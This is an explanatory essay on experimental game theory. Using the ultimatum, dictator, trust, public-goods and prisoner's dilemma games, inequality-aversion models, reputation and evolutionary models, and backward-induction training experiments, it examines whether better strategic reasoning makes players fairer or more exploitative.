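# Does strategic sophistication make agents fairer or more exploitative?

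## Bargaining games, public-goods games and the meanings of strategic sophistication

Strategic sophistication is skill at working out the consequences of one's choices when others are also choosing. Game theory is the mathematical study of such situations. Since the 1950s, experimenters have paid people to play simplified versions of them, in which participants divide a sum of money or decide whether to help a partner at some cost to themselves. Players differ considerably in how well they reason, as do the AI systems that researchers now test with the same games. Researchers have repeatedly asked whether better reasoners, human or AI, treat others more fairly or take more from them.

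Two strangers who will never meet again play a game in which the sender can keep $5 or pass it to the receiver. If the sender passes it on, it grows to $20, and the receiver either returns $10 or keeps everything. A receiver who is unusually good at games will immediately see that keeping the $20 carries no penalty. They will also see that the sender took a risk that created an extra $15, and that returning $10 leaves both players better off than they began. Strategic skill makes both facts clear but does not determine which one the receiver will act on.

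Returning the $10 is fair in the sense used here, which is dividing gains nearly equally or by a rule all parties could accept. Experimenters measure fairness by offers, gifts and rejections. The sender who passes on the $5 cooperates, because the choice costs the sender something and benefits the other player by more. A receiver who keeps the $20 exploits the sender, which means gaining at another's expense by using their trust, error or weaker position. Exploitation is narrower than selfishness, since two players who care only about money and expect the same of each other may both behave selfishly without exploiting each other.

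### Five games and how people play them

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum, say $10 in whole dollars. The responder either accepts the split or rejects it, in which case both get nothing. Game theorists solve the game by backward induction, working out the last move first and reasoning back to the start. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive amount, because $1 is better than nothing. The proposer foresees this, offers $1 and keeps $9.

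Few people play that way. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) pooled 75 results from 37 papers. Proposers offered 40.4% of the sum on average, and responders turned down 16.2% of offers. Average offers varied widely between studies. In one, 21 participants in Peru offered 26%, while in another, 11 in Japan offered 51%. Raising the stakes from the smallest in the data to the largest, worth 17.6% of a country's yearly output per head, lowered the share offered by less than six percentage points. Proposers who had played before offered less than beginners, but responders' experience made no clear difference to how often they refused.

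The dictator game takes away the responder's veto. One player divides the $10 and the other has no say, so a dictator who wants only money keeps all of it. Yet average giving is between 20% and 30% of the sum, depending on which experiments one pools. About a third of dictators give nothing and about a fifth split equally. Giving falls by about half when the procedure prevents even the experimenter from knowing who gave what. *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011), a widely used meta-study, reported no significant effect from letting dictators take money from the other player as well as give it. Zhang and Ortmann re-examined the data in 2014 and found that the option to take did make people give less, though the study's other results were robust.

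The opening example was a simplified trust game. In the fuller version, the sender chooses how much of, say, $10 to send, the experimenter triples it, and the receiver chooses how much to return. If the sender sends $5, the receiver gets $15, and a return of $8 leaves the sender with $13 and the receiver with $7. By backward induction, a receiver who cares only about money returns nothing, so a sender who cares only about money sends nothing, and both miss the gain from tripling. In practice, senders send about half their money, and receivers return a little over a third of what they receive. *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) covers 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. The amount sent depended on whether the experimenter paid everyone or only a random few, and on whether the partner was simulated. The multiplier affected how much receivers returned, so results from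 trust games with different designs are hard to compare directly.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs below come from one of eight versions that participants played in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2024). The row player's earnings come first in each cell.

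| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player cooperates** | 500, 500 | 90, 600 |
| **Row player defects** | 600, 90 | 200, 200 |

Defecting earns 600 rather than 500 against a cooperator, and 200 rather than 90 against a defector. It is therefore a dominant action, meaning it earns more whatever the other player does. Mutual defection is also the game's only equilibrium, the only outcome in which neither player could gain by changing strategy alone. Yet both players would earn more than twice as much if both cooperated. Participants played the eight versions without learning the results until the end. Depending on the version, between 28% and 49% of students at the University of Nottingham cooperated, as did between 40% and 60% of workers on an online job platform.

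Backward induction can rule out an equilibrium. Suppose the responder in an ultimatum game plans to refuse any offer under $4, and the proposer, knowing this, offers $4. Neither gains by changing strategy alone, so the pair of strategies is an equilibrium. Backward induction rules it out because a responder who wants only money would accept a lower offer once it was made, although one who resents low offers would refuse it.

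The public-goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Each member receives an endowment and decides how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and shares it equally among all members, whatever each put in. A member's payoff is

payoff = e − c + (m × C) / N

where e is the endowment, c the member's own contribution, C the total of all contributions, m the multiplier and N the size of the group. Suppose four people have 20 tokens each and the multiplier is 1.6. Ana contributes 20, Ben and Carla 10 each, and Dev nothing. The pot of 40 grows to 64, and everyone receives 16. Ana ends with 16 tokens, Ben and Carla with 26, and Dev with 36. Had Dev also put in 20, the pot would have paid everyone 24, and Dev would have finished with 24 instead of 36.

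Each token contributed returns 0.4 to its owner and yields 1.6 to the group. Suchon and Théroude (2025), in *Cooperation across the inequality divide*, state the general condition that the return per token to each member, m/N, must be below 1, so that the contributor loses, while N times that return must be above 1, so that the group gains. Free-riding, or taking a share of the common benefit while contributing little or nothing, is then the dominant action. The four players end with 20 tokens each if they all contribute nothing and 32 each if they all contribute everything.

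People typically begin by contributing 40% to 60% of their endowment. Contributions then fall over the rounds, and about 70% of players give nothing in the last one. Zelmer (2003), in *Linear Public Goods Experiments*, combined 27 studies covering 711 groups. A higher return per token, communication and keeping the same people together all raised contributions, while groups of experienced participants contributed less. Suchon and Théroude, with data from 24 studies, report a higher average of 58.6% for groups with equal endowments, but their data include games in which members could punish one another, which is known to raise contributions.

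The decline over rounds has at least two explanations, both relevant to the question about sophistication. Players may gradually learn that free-riding pays. Or they may be conditional cooperators, who are willing to contribute as long as others do and cut back after meeting a few free-riders. Suchon and Théroude describe conditional cooperation as the prevalent explanation. If it is right, the players' beliefs about the group have changed, but their values and their understanding of the rules may be the same as in round one.

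### Goals, beliefs and calculation

Any move in these games depends on what a player wants, what the player believes about the others, and how well the player calculates. A $2 offer out of $10 may come from greed, from a belief that this responder will take anything, or from a sound estimate of how much refusals are likely to cost. Generous offers are just as ambiguous. Oosterbeek and colleagues describe the common view that proposers combine some taste for fairness with a fear that small offers will be rejected. A proposer with no taste for fairness will still offer $4 if that offer earns the most against responders who tend to reject low offers.

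Comparing the games helps separate the motives. Recipients in the dictator game cannot refuse, so the drop in offers from 40% in the ultimatum game to between 20% and 30% in the dictator game suggests that a good part of an ultimatum offer is meant to prevent rejection. The estimate is rough because different people played the two games under different procedures. Rejections are easier to interpret. A responder who refuses $2 already knows the offer and will get nothing by refusing it, so unless they misunderstood the game, they cared about something besides money.

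Researchers disagree about whether greed or fear does more to stop people cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma. Mengel (2018), in *Risk and Temptation*, compared 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants. Temptation is the extra money from defecting against a cooperator (600 against 500 in the table), and risk is the loss from cooperating when the other player defects (90 against 200). In games played only once, risk best explained the differences in cooperation. In a summary for LSE, Mengel concluded that worry about being exploited usually matters more than greed, and gave the television show *Golden Balls* as an example. Its two finalists each choose to split or steal a jackpot. A player whose opponent steals gets nothing either way, so splitting carries no risk, and contestants split surprisingly often.

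Gächter and colleagues object that some games in Mengel's data are not proper prisoner's dilemmas, including games with this feature, where defecting against a defector gains nothing. When they kept only the 36 games that met both standard conditions, neither risk nor temptation had a significant effect, though 36 games is a small sample for detecting one. Their own experiments, with 1,993 participants, are stronger evidence because they changed one feature of the payoffs at a time. Risk had no significant effect in any of them. The most consistent influence was how much more mutual cooperation paid than mutual defection, which looks more like a concern for joint gains than fear or greed.

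Beliefs still matter. Gächter and colleagues also asked participants how likely the other player was to cooperate. Among the students, the correlation between this belief and their own choice was 0.48. Some of that may be projection, since people who intend to cooperate may assume that others will too. But only about a third of the students made the same choice in all eight games (25% always defected and 8% always cooperated). The rest switched as the payoffs changed.

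A far larger study shows how wrong such beliefs can be. *Global Evidence on Cooperation* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2025) reports how more than 50,000 people in 125 countries made a single decision. In the American version, participants could take $100, or take $70 and have $400 go to a climate charity if an unknown partner also took $70. Worldwide, 69% chose the smaller sum. According to Frankfurt School's *Homo cooperans*, an account of the research, participants had expected only 47% of their compatriots to do so, and simple information about others' attitudes and behaviour made people more cooperative. Unlike in a standard prisoner's dilemma, the gain goes to a charity rather than to the partner, and people may feel differently about the climate than about a stranger's earnings. Even so, the study shows how players could become more cooperative just by predicting others more accurately,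 without any change in their own preferences.

### Four things researchers call sophistication

Studies of strategic skill measure different things. Some compare people who have had formal training, such as a course in game theory, with people who have not. Others measure general cognitive ability with reasoning tests. Others estimate how many steps ahead a player thinks about other players, and still others vary how long people deliberate by hurrying some and making others wait. A player can easily rank high on one of these measures and low on another. For example, an untrained player may think for ten minutes and still misread the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma that a trained player would recognise in two seconds.

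Depth of reasoning about others is the least familiar of the four. The standard illustration is a guessing game in which everyone in a large group picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. In the theory of level-k reasoning, a level-0 player picks at random, so a group of them averages 50. A level-1 player expects level-0 opponents and picks 33, two-thirds of 50. A level-2 player expects level-1 opponents and picks 22, and a level-3 player picks 15. Repeating this reasoning indefinitely leads to 0, the game's only equilibrium.

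Most people's guesses fit one or two steps of reasoning, so somebody who picks 0 usually loses. If nearly everyone else is at level 1, the winning guess is about 22. Playing well requires a realistic view of how far other people will follow the logic, as well as the ability to follow it oneself, so performance in this kind of test depends on both calculation and beliefs about others.

None of the four measures selfishness. In the public-goods example, a member who wants the group to earn as much as possible contributes all 20 tokens. Understanding the multiplier better makes that member more certain of the choice. A selfish member who misreads the rules may contribute 10 by mistake. Because nobody can contribute less than nothing, selfish players' mistakes can only raise contributions, so their confusion looks the same as generosity. If a lesson in game theory then lowers contributions, the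 students may be no greedier than before and may only have learned that contributing reduces their own earnings.

Selection effects and training effects are also hard to tell apart when comparing groups. If economics graduates offered less than other people, for instance, it may be because people already inclined to offer less chose to study economics, or because the instruction changed how they behave. Randomly assigning people to the instruction separates the two effects.

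## What game theory predicts for a better strategist

We can hold a player's goal fixed in theory and improve only their reasoning, which is not possible in most experiments. The effect on behaviour depends on the game. An expert who wants only money keeps the whole sum in the dictator game, gives away 40% of it in a realistic ultimatum game, and may cooperate for hundreds of rounds in a long prisoner's dilemma.

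### The best ultimatum offer for a selfish expert

If two players have $10 to divide in whole dollars and both want only money, backward induction leads to an offer of $1. The responder might also accept $0, since they get nothing either way. Against ordinary people, the proposer has to estimate how often they accept each amount.

In *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, Fehr and Schmidt (1999) used ultimatum experiments from several countries to estimate what responders will accept. They assumed that 30% of responders accept any offer, 30% insist on at least a quarter of the sum, 30% on at least a third, and 10% on at least four-ninths. In a $10 game, those shares give the following results.

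| Offer | Responders who accept | Proposer keeps if accepted | Proposer's expected earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 30% | $9 | $2.70 |
| $2 | 30% | $8 | $2.40 |
| $3 | 60% | $7 | $4.20 |
| $4 | 90% | $6 | $5.40 |
| $5 | 100% | $5 | $5.00 |

The selfish expert therefore offers $4. This answer depends on the acceptance rates, which are round figures that fit the experiments only roughly. If more than 77% of responders accepted $3, then $3 would become the best offer.

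Better reasoning can raise or lower an offer. A selfish proposer who has learned game theory from a textbook may wrongly assume that everyone wants only money, reason correctly from that assumption to an offer of $1, and earn on average half of what the best offer would have earned. Another selfish proposer may offer $5 out of caution and give up 40 cents on average. If both learn how responders really behave, both will offer $4. An observer would see the first become more generous and the second less generous, though neither has changed what they want.

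In the dictator game, where nobody can refuse, the same desire for money leads the expert to give nothing.

### Adding a dislike of inequality

Fehr and Schmidt wanted to explain why people often share in bargaining experiments but behave selfishly in competitive markets. They kept the usual assumption that players reason well and changed the goal. Some people, they proposed, dislike unequal outcomes, especially when they are the ones with less. For two players, the value that a person places on an outcome is

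U = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0)

where x is the person's own money and y the other player's. The number α measures how much the person minds being behind, and β how much they mind being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, below 1 and no larger than α. Someone with both numbers at zero cares only about money.

A responder with α = 1 rejects an offer of $3, which leaves the proposer with $7, because accepting is worth 3 − (7 − 3) = −1 and rejecting is worth 0. The same responder accepts $4, which is worth 4 − (6 − 4) = 2. In general, the smallest acceptable share is α/(1 + 2α), which is always below one half. A responder who rejects $3 for this reason has made no mistake, so a course in game theory would give them no reason to accept it.

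A dictator who is ahead narrows the gap by $2 for every $1 given away. If β is above 0.5, the dictator gives until the shares are equal, and if it is below 0.5, the dictator gives nothing. In one experiment that Fehr and Schmidt cite, however, about 60% of dictators gave something but less than half. Fehr and Schmidt suggest that the dislike of being ahead may weaken as the gap shrinks, which would allow for such gifts.

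Fear of rejection can make a mild taste for equality look like a strong one. A person with a β of 0.3 keeps all $10 in the dictator game. In the ultimatum game above, offering $4 is worth 0.9 × (6 − 0.3 × 2) = 4.86 to them and offering $5 is worth 5.00, so they offer an equal split. Any β above about 0.22 produces that offer.

People who dislike inequality may act selfishly because they reason well about others. In a public-goods game with four members, suppose each token contributed returns half a token to everyone. Members whose aversion to being ahead (β) is below 0.5 will never contribute. The others might, but they also dislike being behind, so they give nothing if they foresee even one free-rider. A naive member who didn't foresee the free-rider would contribute more. In Fehr and Schmidt's assumed population, 40% of people have a high enough β to contribute, so a random group of four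 has a 2.6% chance of containing only such people.

If group members can pay to punish one another after seeing the contributions, selfish members who foresee the punishment may contribute to avoid it, even though they still care only about money. The threat is credible as long as someone in the group dislikes earning less than a free rider enough to pay for the punishment. Fehr and Schmidt calculate that 61% of randomly formed groups could then sustain full contributions.

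Competition has the opposite effect. When several proposers compete for a deal with one responder, who can accept only the highest offer, the responder ends up with everything, however much the proposers dislike inequality. No single proposer can prevent an unequal result, so each prefers to outbid the rest. In experiments in four countries with nine competing proposers, the responder was getting everything within about six rounds.

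The model's success with ultimatum offers is weak evidence for it, because Fehr and Schmidt chose their population to match those offers. Its predictions for other games are a better test, though they call their comparison crude. The model implies that almost everyone should end up contributing nothing to a public good when players can't punish each other. In the experiments they reviewed, 73% of players contributed nothing in the final round.

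### The prisoner's dilemma with a future

In a version of the prisoner's dilemma often used in experiments, each player earns 48 if both cooperate and 25 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 50 and the cooperator earns 12. A selfish expert has no reason to cooperate when the game is played once and both players move simultaneously, although the philosopher David Gauthier argued that rational agents would accept limits on such self-interested reasoning.

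The prediction changes if one player moves first and the other sees the move. If the first mover cooperates, the second mover gets 48 by cooperating too. Defecting is worth 50 − 38β, because it leaves the second mover 38 ahead, so cooperating is better for anyone with even a slight dislike of being ahead (β above about 0.05). In Fehr and Schmidt's assumed population, 70% of people have a β that high. A selfish first mover can therefore expect 0.7 × 48 + 0.3 × 12 = 37.2 from cooperating, compared with 25 from defecting, so the expert cooperates and relies on the other player's sense of fairness.

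Repetition can support cooperation even between two players who are both known to be selfish. Suppose that after every round the game continues with probability δ. Both players follow an unforgiving strategy, known as the grim trigger: they cooperate until the other defects, then defect for the rest of the game. A player who keeps cooperating expects

48 + 48δ + 48δ² + … = 48/(1 − δ)

while a player who defects now gets 50 once and 25 in every later round:

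50 + 25δ + 25δ² + … = 50 + 25δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both by (1 − δ) shows that cooperating yields at least as many points as defecting when 48 ≥ 50 − 25δ, or δ ≥ 2/25 = 0.08. Defecting gains only 2 points in the current round and loses 23 in each later round, so even a small chance of further rounds is enough to support cooperation. At δ = 0.08, the game lasts fewer than 1.1 rounds on average.

Yet defecting in every round is also an equilibrium, whatever the value of δ. If the other player is going to defect regardless, cooperating in the first round costs 13 points and achieves nothing. A careful player has to ask how cooperation fares when the partner's strategy is uncertain. Suppose the partner is equally likely to be an unforgiving cooperator or a constant defector. Adding up a player's earnings against the two partners, and multiplying by (1 − δ) as before, gives

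unforgiving cooperation: 48 + 12(1 − δ) + 25δ = 60 + 13δ

constant defection: 50(1 − δ) + 25δ + 25 = 75 − 25δ

Cooperation does better when δ is at least 15/38, or about 0.395. Game theorists then call cooperation risk dominant, meaning it is the better choice for someone who thinks the two types of partner are equally likely.

When δ is between 0.08 and 0.395, cooperation can be an equilibrium, but only players who are fairly confident in each other will choose it. At δ = 0.2, a player must believe there is at least a 78% chance that the partner is an unforgiving cooperator. The required probability falls to 38% at δ = 0.5 and 16% at δ = 0.75. Two equally skilled experts with the same goal can therefore make opposite choices because they expect different things of their partners.

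In *Higher Intelligence Groups Have Higher Cooperation Rates in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2014) ran this game at δ = 0.5 and δ = 0.75, so cooperation was the safer choice in both. Even that does not guarantee cooperation. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) found across many experiments that cooperation is more likely when it can be an equilibrium, but far from certain.

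Long games also have equilibria in which one side does much better. In one example, both players cooperate for two rounds out of three, and in the third round one defects while the other cooperates. The favoured player averages about 48.7 points a round and the other 36. If the disadvantaged player ever refuses, both defect from then on and earn 25 points a round each. If δ is high enough, the disadvantaged player's best response is to accept the arrangement. When there is no last round, almost any division that gives both players more than mutual defection can be an equilibrium, so skill at finding equilibria does not lead players to the equal one in particular.

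### When both players know the last round

If both players know that the game will end after round 100, backward induction rules out cooperation. Selfish players defect in round 100 because no later round remains in which they could be punished. Nothing they do in round 99 can change that, so they defect then too, and the same argument applies to every earlier round. Two selfish experts, each certain that the other reasons this way, therefore earn 25 points a round, while two players who had never heard of backward induction might earn 48 a round for most of the game.

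In early experiments, people commonly cooperated for at least part of a finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) showed that selfish, rational players can also cooperate if one is slightly unsure what kind of player the other is. In the model, the column player thinks there is a small probability, ε, that the row player can only play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. Otherwise, the row player is selfish and rational.

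If the row player ever defects after a round in which the column player cooperated, the column player learns that its partner is a selfish expert, because tit-for-tat would never do that. Both then defect until the end. Early in a long game, the row player would lose far more from this mutual defection than it could gain from one successful defection. A selfish row player therefore imitates tit-for-tat.

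The column player has a reason to cooperate. It can cooperate until the row player defects and then defect for good. If the row player is playing tit-for-tat, which has probability ε, this earns 23 points more than mutual defection in every remaining round. If not, it loses at most 13 points in total. With n rounds left, the expected gain over mutual defection is at least 23εn − 13. At ε = 0.05, that is positive whenever at least 12 rounds remain, so the column player can cooperate even when 95% sure that the row player is selfish.

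Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds in which either player defects has an upper limit that depends on ε and the payoffs, but not on the length of the game. For equilibria that no other equilibrium improves on for both players, their formula rules out defection until the last 47 rounds, given the payoffs above and ε = 0.1. In a game of 1,000 rounds, both players would cooperate for at least the first 950.

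The formula overstates how early defection should begin. In an example with different payoffs, where the column player is certain of facing tit-for-tat, the formula allows defection in the last ten rounds, although the column player should defect only in the last one. When the column player is uncertain, the final stage is complicated, and Kreps and colleagues do not describe it in full. The row player's cooperation is temporary because a selfish expert cooperates to keep a reputation, which has no use in the final round.

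Cooperation can survive even when the column player knows that the partner is selfish, provided the partner is not sure that she knows. The partner keeps up the imitation in the hope of deceiving her, and she pretends to be deceived because this benefits her too. Unravelling requires both players to know that they are selfish experts, to know that the other knows it, and so on. According to a theorem in *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, a tiny departure from this kind of shared knowledge about the number of rounds also makes cooperation possible. Andreoni and Miller tested the reputation model in the laboratory in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and found that it appeared to predict play well.

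### Selection instead of reasoning

Strategies can also become common without anybody working them out. In evolutionary models, players who earn more leave more offspring or attract more imitators, so their strategies spread. *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game* (Nowak, Page and Sigmund, 2000) applied this idea to players who each have a fixed share they offer as proposers and a fixed smallest share they accept as responders.

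In a simulated population of 100, each player took each role about 50 times per generation. New players copied the traits of successful ones, with small random changes. When nobody knew how others had behaved before, offers and demands both fell close to zero. Selection among players who could not reason thus produced roughly the same result as backward induction.

Nowak and colleagues then let a fraction of the population learn of each accepted deal. Proposers offered the smaller of their usual share and the lowest amount they knew the responder had accepted. Rejecting a low offer still cost money, but accepting one now led to worse offers from other proposers. As more players learned of each deal, offers and demands rose towards an equal split.

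A simpler version with only a high and a low offer shows why information matters. Suppose proposers can't find out who accepts low offers. Lenient players, who offer the high share but would accept the low one, then earn as much as strictly fair players as long as everyone makes high offers. Their numbers can grow by chance, and once there are enough of them, players who make low offers do well and take over. If proposers sometimes discover who accepts low offers, lenient players earn less than strictly fair ones, and fair behaviour can last.

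The equal split depends partly on a rule that Nowak and colleagues imposed, which stops players from demanding more as responders than they would keep as proposers. Without that rule, the researchers note, good information about responders leads to offers of almost the entire sum. The responder can then dictate terms, and the proposer keeps next to nothing. Reputation protects responders in this model, but it produces fairness only if something else limits what they demand.

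In *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021) compared this explanation with models in which rejecting never brings a benefit. In one of those, by Rand and colleagues, rejections survive because random mutations keep reintroducing them. Each mutation replaces a demand with a random one between zero and the full sum, so when most demands are low, mutations raise the average. When Akdeniz and van Veelen limited mutations to small steps up or down, average offers and demands fell substantially.

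Another possible explanation is that people are selfish and reject offers by mistake. Both this explanation and the previous one imply that a minimum demand of zero should be the most common and that higher demands should be steadily rarer. Laboratory data do not show that pattern, which counts against treating rejections as mere errors that better reasoning would remove and favours explanations in which being known to reject low offers has some advantage.

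Selection can undermine cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed end. *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (Nachbar, 1989) found in simulations that defectors eventually exploit and eliminate cooperators, though partial cooperation can flourish for long periods first. *Rational actors, tit-for-tat types, and the evolution of cooperation* (Guttman) put rational and tit-for-tat players into the same evolving population. This mixture could be the source of the uncertainty in the model of Kreps and colleagues, and it explains why rational players would cooperate.

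### Whether smarter players take over

Economists have also asked whether selection would favour strategic skill itself. Stahl (1991), in *Evolution of Smart-n Players*, modelled a population in which some players are "dumb" and each always makes the same move. The rest form a hierarchy like the one in level-k reasoning, except that players at each level know how common the types below them are. Everyone plays the same game throughout, and types that earn more become more common.

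The smarter players never drive out all the dumb ones. If reasoning leads to a single best move, a player who makes that move by habit earns as much as one who worked it out. In Stahl's words, "being right is just as good as being smart". If higher levels of reasoning also take more resources to maintain, the highest levels die out. Mohlin (2009) similarly found that, when players model each other's thinking, evolution leaves a mixture of different and relatively unsophisticated types under plausible assumptions.

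Habit is less useful when the game keeps changing. *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication* (Robalino and Robson, 2014) models a game in which players move in turn and new outcomes keep appearing. Each player knows their own preferences but not the others'. Naive players treat every new situation as unrelated to those they have seen before. Sophisticated players infer others' preferences from their choices and use them to predict what others will do in new situations. If new outcomes appear slowly enough for preferences to be learned, but often enough that naive players keep facing unfamiliar situations, a sophisticated type takes over the population completely, even if sophistication carries a small disadvantage.

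The two models reach different conclusions about whether skill survives because they make different assumptions about novelty. Neither gives skilled players a reason to be kind. The winners in Robalino and Robson's model learn other players' preferences to get more of what they want themselves, and they end up playing as backward induction prescribes. In a one-off ultimatum game between players who cared only about money, the proposer would therefore make the lowest possible offer.

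The table sets out the predictions for an expert who wants only money, with the changes in circumstances or goals that would alter them.

| Game | Expert who wants only money | What would change the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator game, $10 | Gives nothing | A strong dislike of being ahead (β above 0.5): gives $5 |
| Ultimatum game, responder wants only money | Offers $1 | Proposer with β above 0.5: offers $5 |
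| Ultimatum game, Fehr and Schmidt's mix of responders | Offers $4 | Proposer with β above about 0.22: offers $5 |
| Public-goods game, no punishment | Contributes nothing | A credible threat of punishment: contributes |
| Prisoner's dilemma, played once | Defects | Moving first, with a partner likely to return cooperation: cooperates |
| Prisoner's dilemma, continues with probability δ | Can cooperate from δ = 0.08; cooperation is the safer choice from about 0.395 | Low confidence in the partner: defects |
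| Prisoner's dilemma, known last round | Defects throughout | A small chance that the partner plays tit-for-tat: cooperates until near the end of a long game |

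## Experiments that teach people to reason strategically

Teaching people to solve a game is the closest experimenters can come to improving their reasoning without changing their goals. In *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction*, Johnson, Camerer and colleagues (2002) gave participants a short lesson in backward induction for a bargaining game in which the money shrinks each time the players fail to agree. Participants then cut their offers by about a third. But the offers went to a computer, so the drop is weaker evidence about fairness than it first appears.

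### Bargaining over a shrinking sum

Player 1 proposes how to divide $5. If player 2 refuses, the sum falls to $2.50 and player 2 makes a proposal. If player 1 refuses that, the sum falls to $1.25 and player 1 makes the last proposal. If player 2 refuses again, both get nothing.

If both players want only money, player 2 would accept a cent in the last round, so player 1 can count on almost all of the $1.25. In the second round, player 2 must therefore offer player 1 about $1.25 of the $2.50 and can keep the rest. Player 1 then has to offer about $1.25 in the first round and keeps about $3.75 of the $5. Camerer and Johnson (1993) give the same solution in an earlier study of the game, *Cognition and framing in sequential bargaining for gains and losses*. The equilibrium offer is the second sum minus the third, so it doesn't depend on the $5.

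Untrained participants offered each other $2.11 on average, which is closer to an equal split than to $1.25. Generosity is one possible reason, but a selfish player with limited foresight might offer even more. A selfish player who looks only one round ahead sees that player 2 will control the $2.50 and concludes that player 2 will refuse anything less. A selfish player who considers only the first round, and expects player 2 to care only about money, offers a cent. Greater foresight therefore raises the selfish offer from a cent to $2.50, then lowers it to $1.25.

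A dislike of inequality can produce nearly the same average even if players make no mistakes. For example, this can happen when both players have α = 1 and β = 0 in Fehr and Schmidt's formula from the previous section, so that each minds being behind but not being ahead, and both know this about each other.

- In round 3, player 2 refuses less than a third of the $1.25, which leaves player 1 with $0.83.
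- In round 2, player 1 accepts $1.11 of the $2.50. Being 28 cents behind makes that worth $0.83, as much as going on. Player 2 keeps $1.39.
- In round 1, player 2 accepts $2.13 of the $5. Being 74 cents behind makes that worth $1.39.

If players reasoned perfectly and resented getting less than the other player, they would thus offer $2.13, two cents from the observed average. Offers between people fit both this explanation and limited foresight, so Johnson and colleagues also recorded what players looked at and had some of them bargain with a computer.

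### What players looked at

Participants knew the rules but had to look up the sums, which the software hid in separate boxes on the screen. A box opened when a player moved the cursor into it. Players could open the boxes as often as they liked, and the software recorded which ones they opened, in what order and for how long. The sums changed slightly from game to game, so players could not rely on memory. A player who reasons backwards should start with the third sum, compare it with the second, and only then turn to the first.

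Untrained players did almost the opposite. Crawford (2006) reports in *Look-ups as the Windows of the Strategic Soul* that they spent 60–75% of their looking time on the first sum, 20–30% on the second and only 5–10% on the third. Camerer (1997) reports in *Progress in Behavioral Game Theory* that they never opened the second box on 19% of trials and never opened the third on 10%. Players who skip either box can't have worked out the equilibrium, whether or not they care about fairness, because both later sums affect the answer either way. Still, Camerer thinks ignoring the later rounds might be sensible, since nearly 90% of trials ended after the first.

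Long looks at the first sum are hard to interpret, because a player who only wants to split the money equally needs to know little beyond the $5. A more informative result is that players who more often looked at the later sums or moved backwards through the boxes tended to make and accept offers closer to the equilibrium, though Crawford calls this tendency weak.

The way trained participants searched makes it less likely that players opened the boxes in an arbitrary order, memorised the amounts and did the working in their heads. These participants were taught backward induction but not how to search the screen, yet afterwards they opened the boxes in roughly the order it requires.

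Limited foresight also appears where fairness has no obvious role. In *High-Stakes Failures of Backward Induction*, Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues (2022) analysed more than 40 years of the American television show *The Price Is Right*, in which contestants take turns in a game that backward induction can solve. Many contestants seemed to think only about beating the next person, ignoring anyone who came later. Their choices improved over the years, which suggests learning. The prizes were large, so small stakes can't fully explain why people fail to reason backwards in the laboratory.

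Poor reasoning can also look like trust. In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to end the game by taking the larger part of a pot or let the pot grow. Selfish players who reason backwards take the larger part immediately, although both could gain by waiting. Crosetto and Mantovani (2012), in *Availability of Information and Representation Effects in the Centipede Game*, found that making payoff information less available moved play further from immediate taking. Changing how the payoffs appear seems unlikely to make people kinder.

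Difficult bargaining may also push people towards equal shares. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025) links more complex bargaining to more egalitarian behaviour in laboratory experiments at Caltech and the University of California, Irvine. An equal split is easy to find and defend, so it may appeal to people who can't work out the best offer.

### Robots and a lesson in backward induction

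In a separate treatment, participants played against a computer, knowing that it would play rationally to maximize its own earnings. After four games, they received training in backward induction and then continued playing against it. In a third treatment, people with this training bargained with people without it. The first three averages below come from an earlier version of the paper (Johnson, Camerer and colleagues, 1998). The fourth follows from the 2002 version, which reports that offers were halfway between $1.25 and $2.11 when trained and untrained people bargained with each other.

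| Who bargained | Average first offer |
|---|---|
| Untrained people with each other | $2.11 |
| Untrained people with a robot | $1.84 |
| Trained people with a robot | $1.22 |
| Trained people with untrained people | about $1.68 |

If people disliked inequality and reasoned perfectly, they would offer $2.13 to someone like themselves and $1.25 to a robot, assuming they feel no envy towards a machine. Untrained participants offered robots 59 cents more than the predicted $1.25. Johnson and colleagues conclude that theories cannot explain the results if they assume that players care about fairness but still reason perfectly.

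Replacing human opponents with robots lowered offers by 27 cents, and the lesson lowered them by another 62 cents. Untrained people's offers to each other were 86 cents above the equilibrium, so about a third of the excess may be due to fairness and the rest to poor calculation. In 1998, Johnson and colleagues similarly attributed most of the excess to limited computation and some to fairness.

However, not all of the 27 cents can be attributed to concern for others. Crawford points out that the robot removes uncertainty about the partner as well as any reason to be fair. Someone who doesn't care about fairness might still offer a person more than a robot, because people sometimes refuse low offers out of anger. But the robot treatment may not remove every social motive, since some participants could have felt they were taking money from the experimenters.

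The estimate also depends on the order of the comparisons. Trained people bargaining with untrained people ended up 43 cents below the original average, and replacing the untrained people with robots accounts for another 46 cents. By this comparison, bargaining with people rather than robots matters about as much as the training. Crawford (2015), in *Measuring cognition in economic decisions*, puts the split at roughly half cognitive limits and half revenge motives, meaning responders' willingness to punish unfair offers and proposers' expectation that they will. The effects of fairness and calculation may not simply add up, because a player who understands the game better also sees more clearly what could be lost if the other side refuses.

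### Why lower offers to robots do not show greater selfishness

Selfish and egalitarian players who understand the game have the same reason to offer a robot $1.25, because a larger offer would not benefit any other participant. The fall in offers from $1.84 to $1.22 therefore shows that people learned to calculate the equilibrium. The experiment could not have detected a change in how much they cared about other people.

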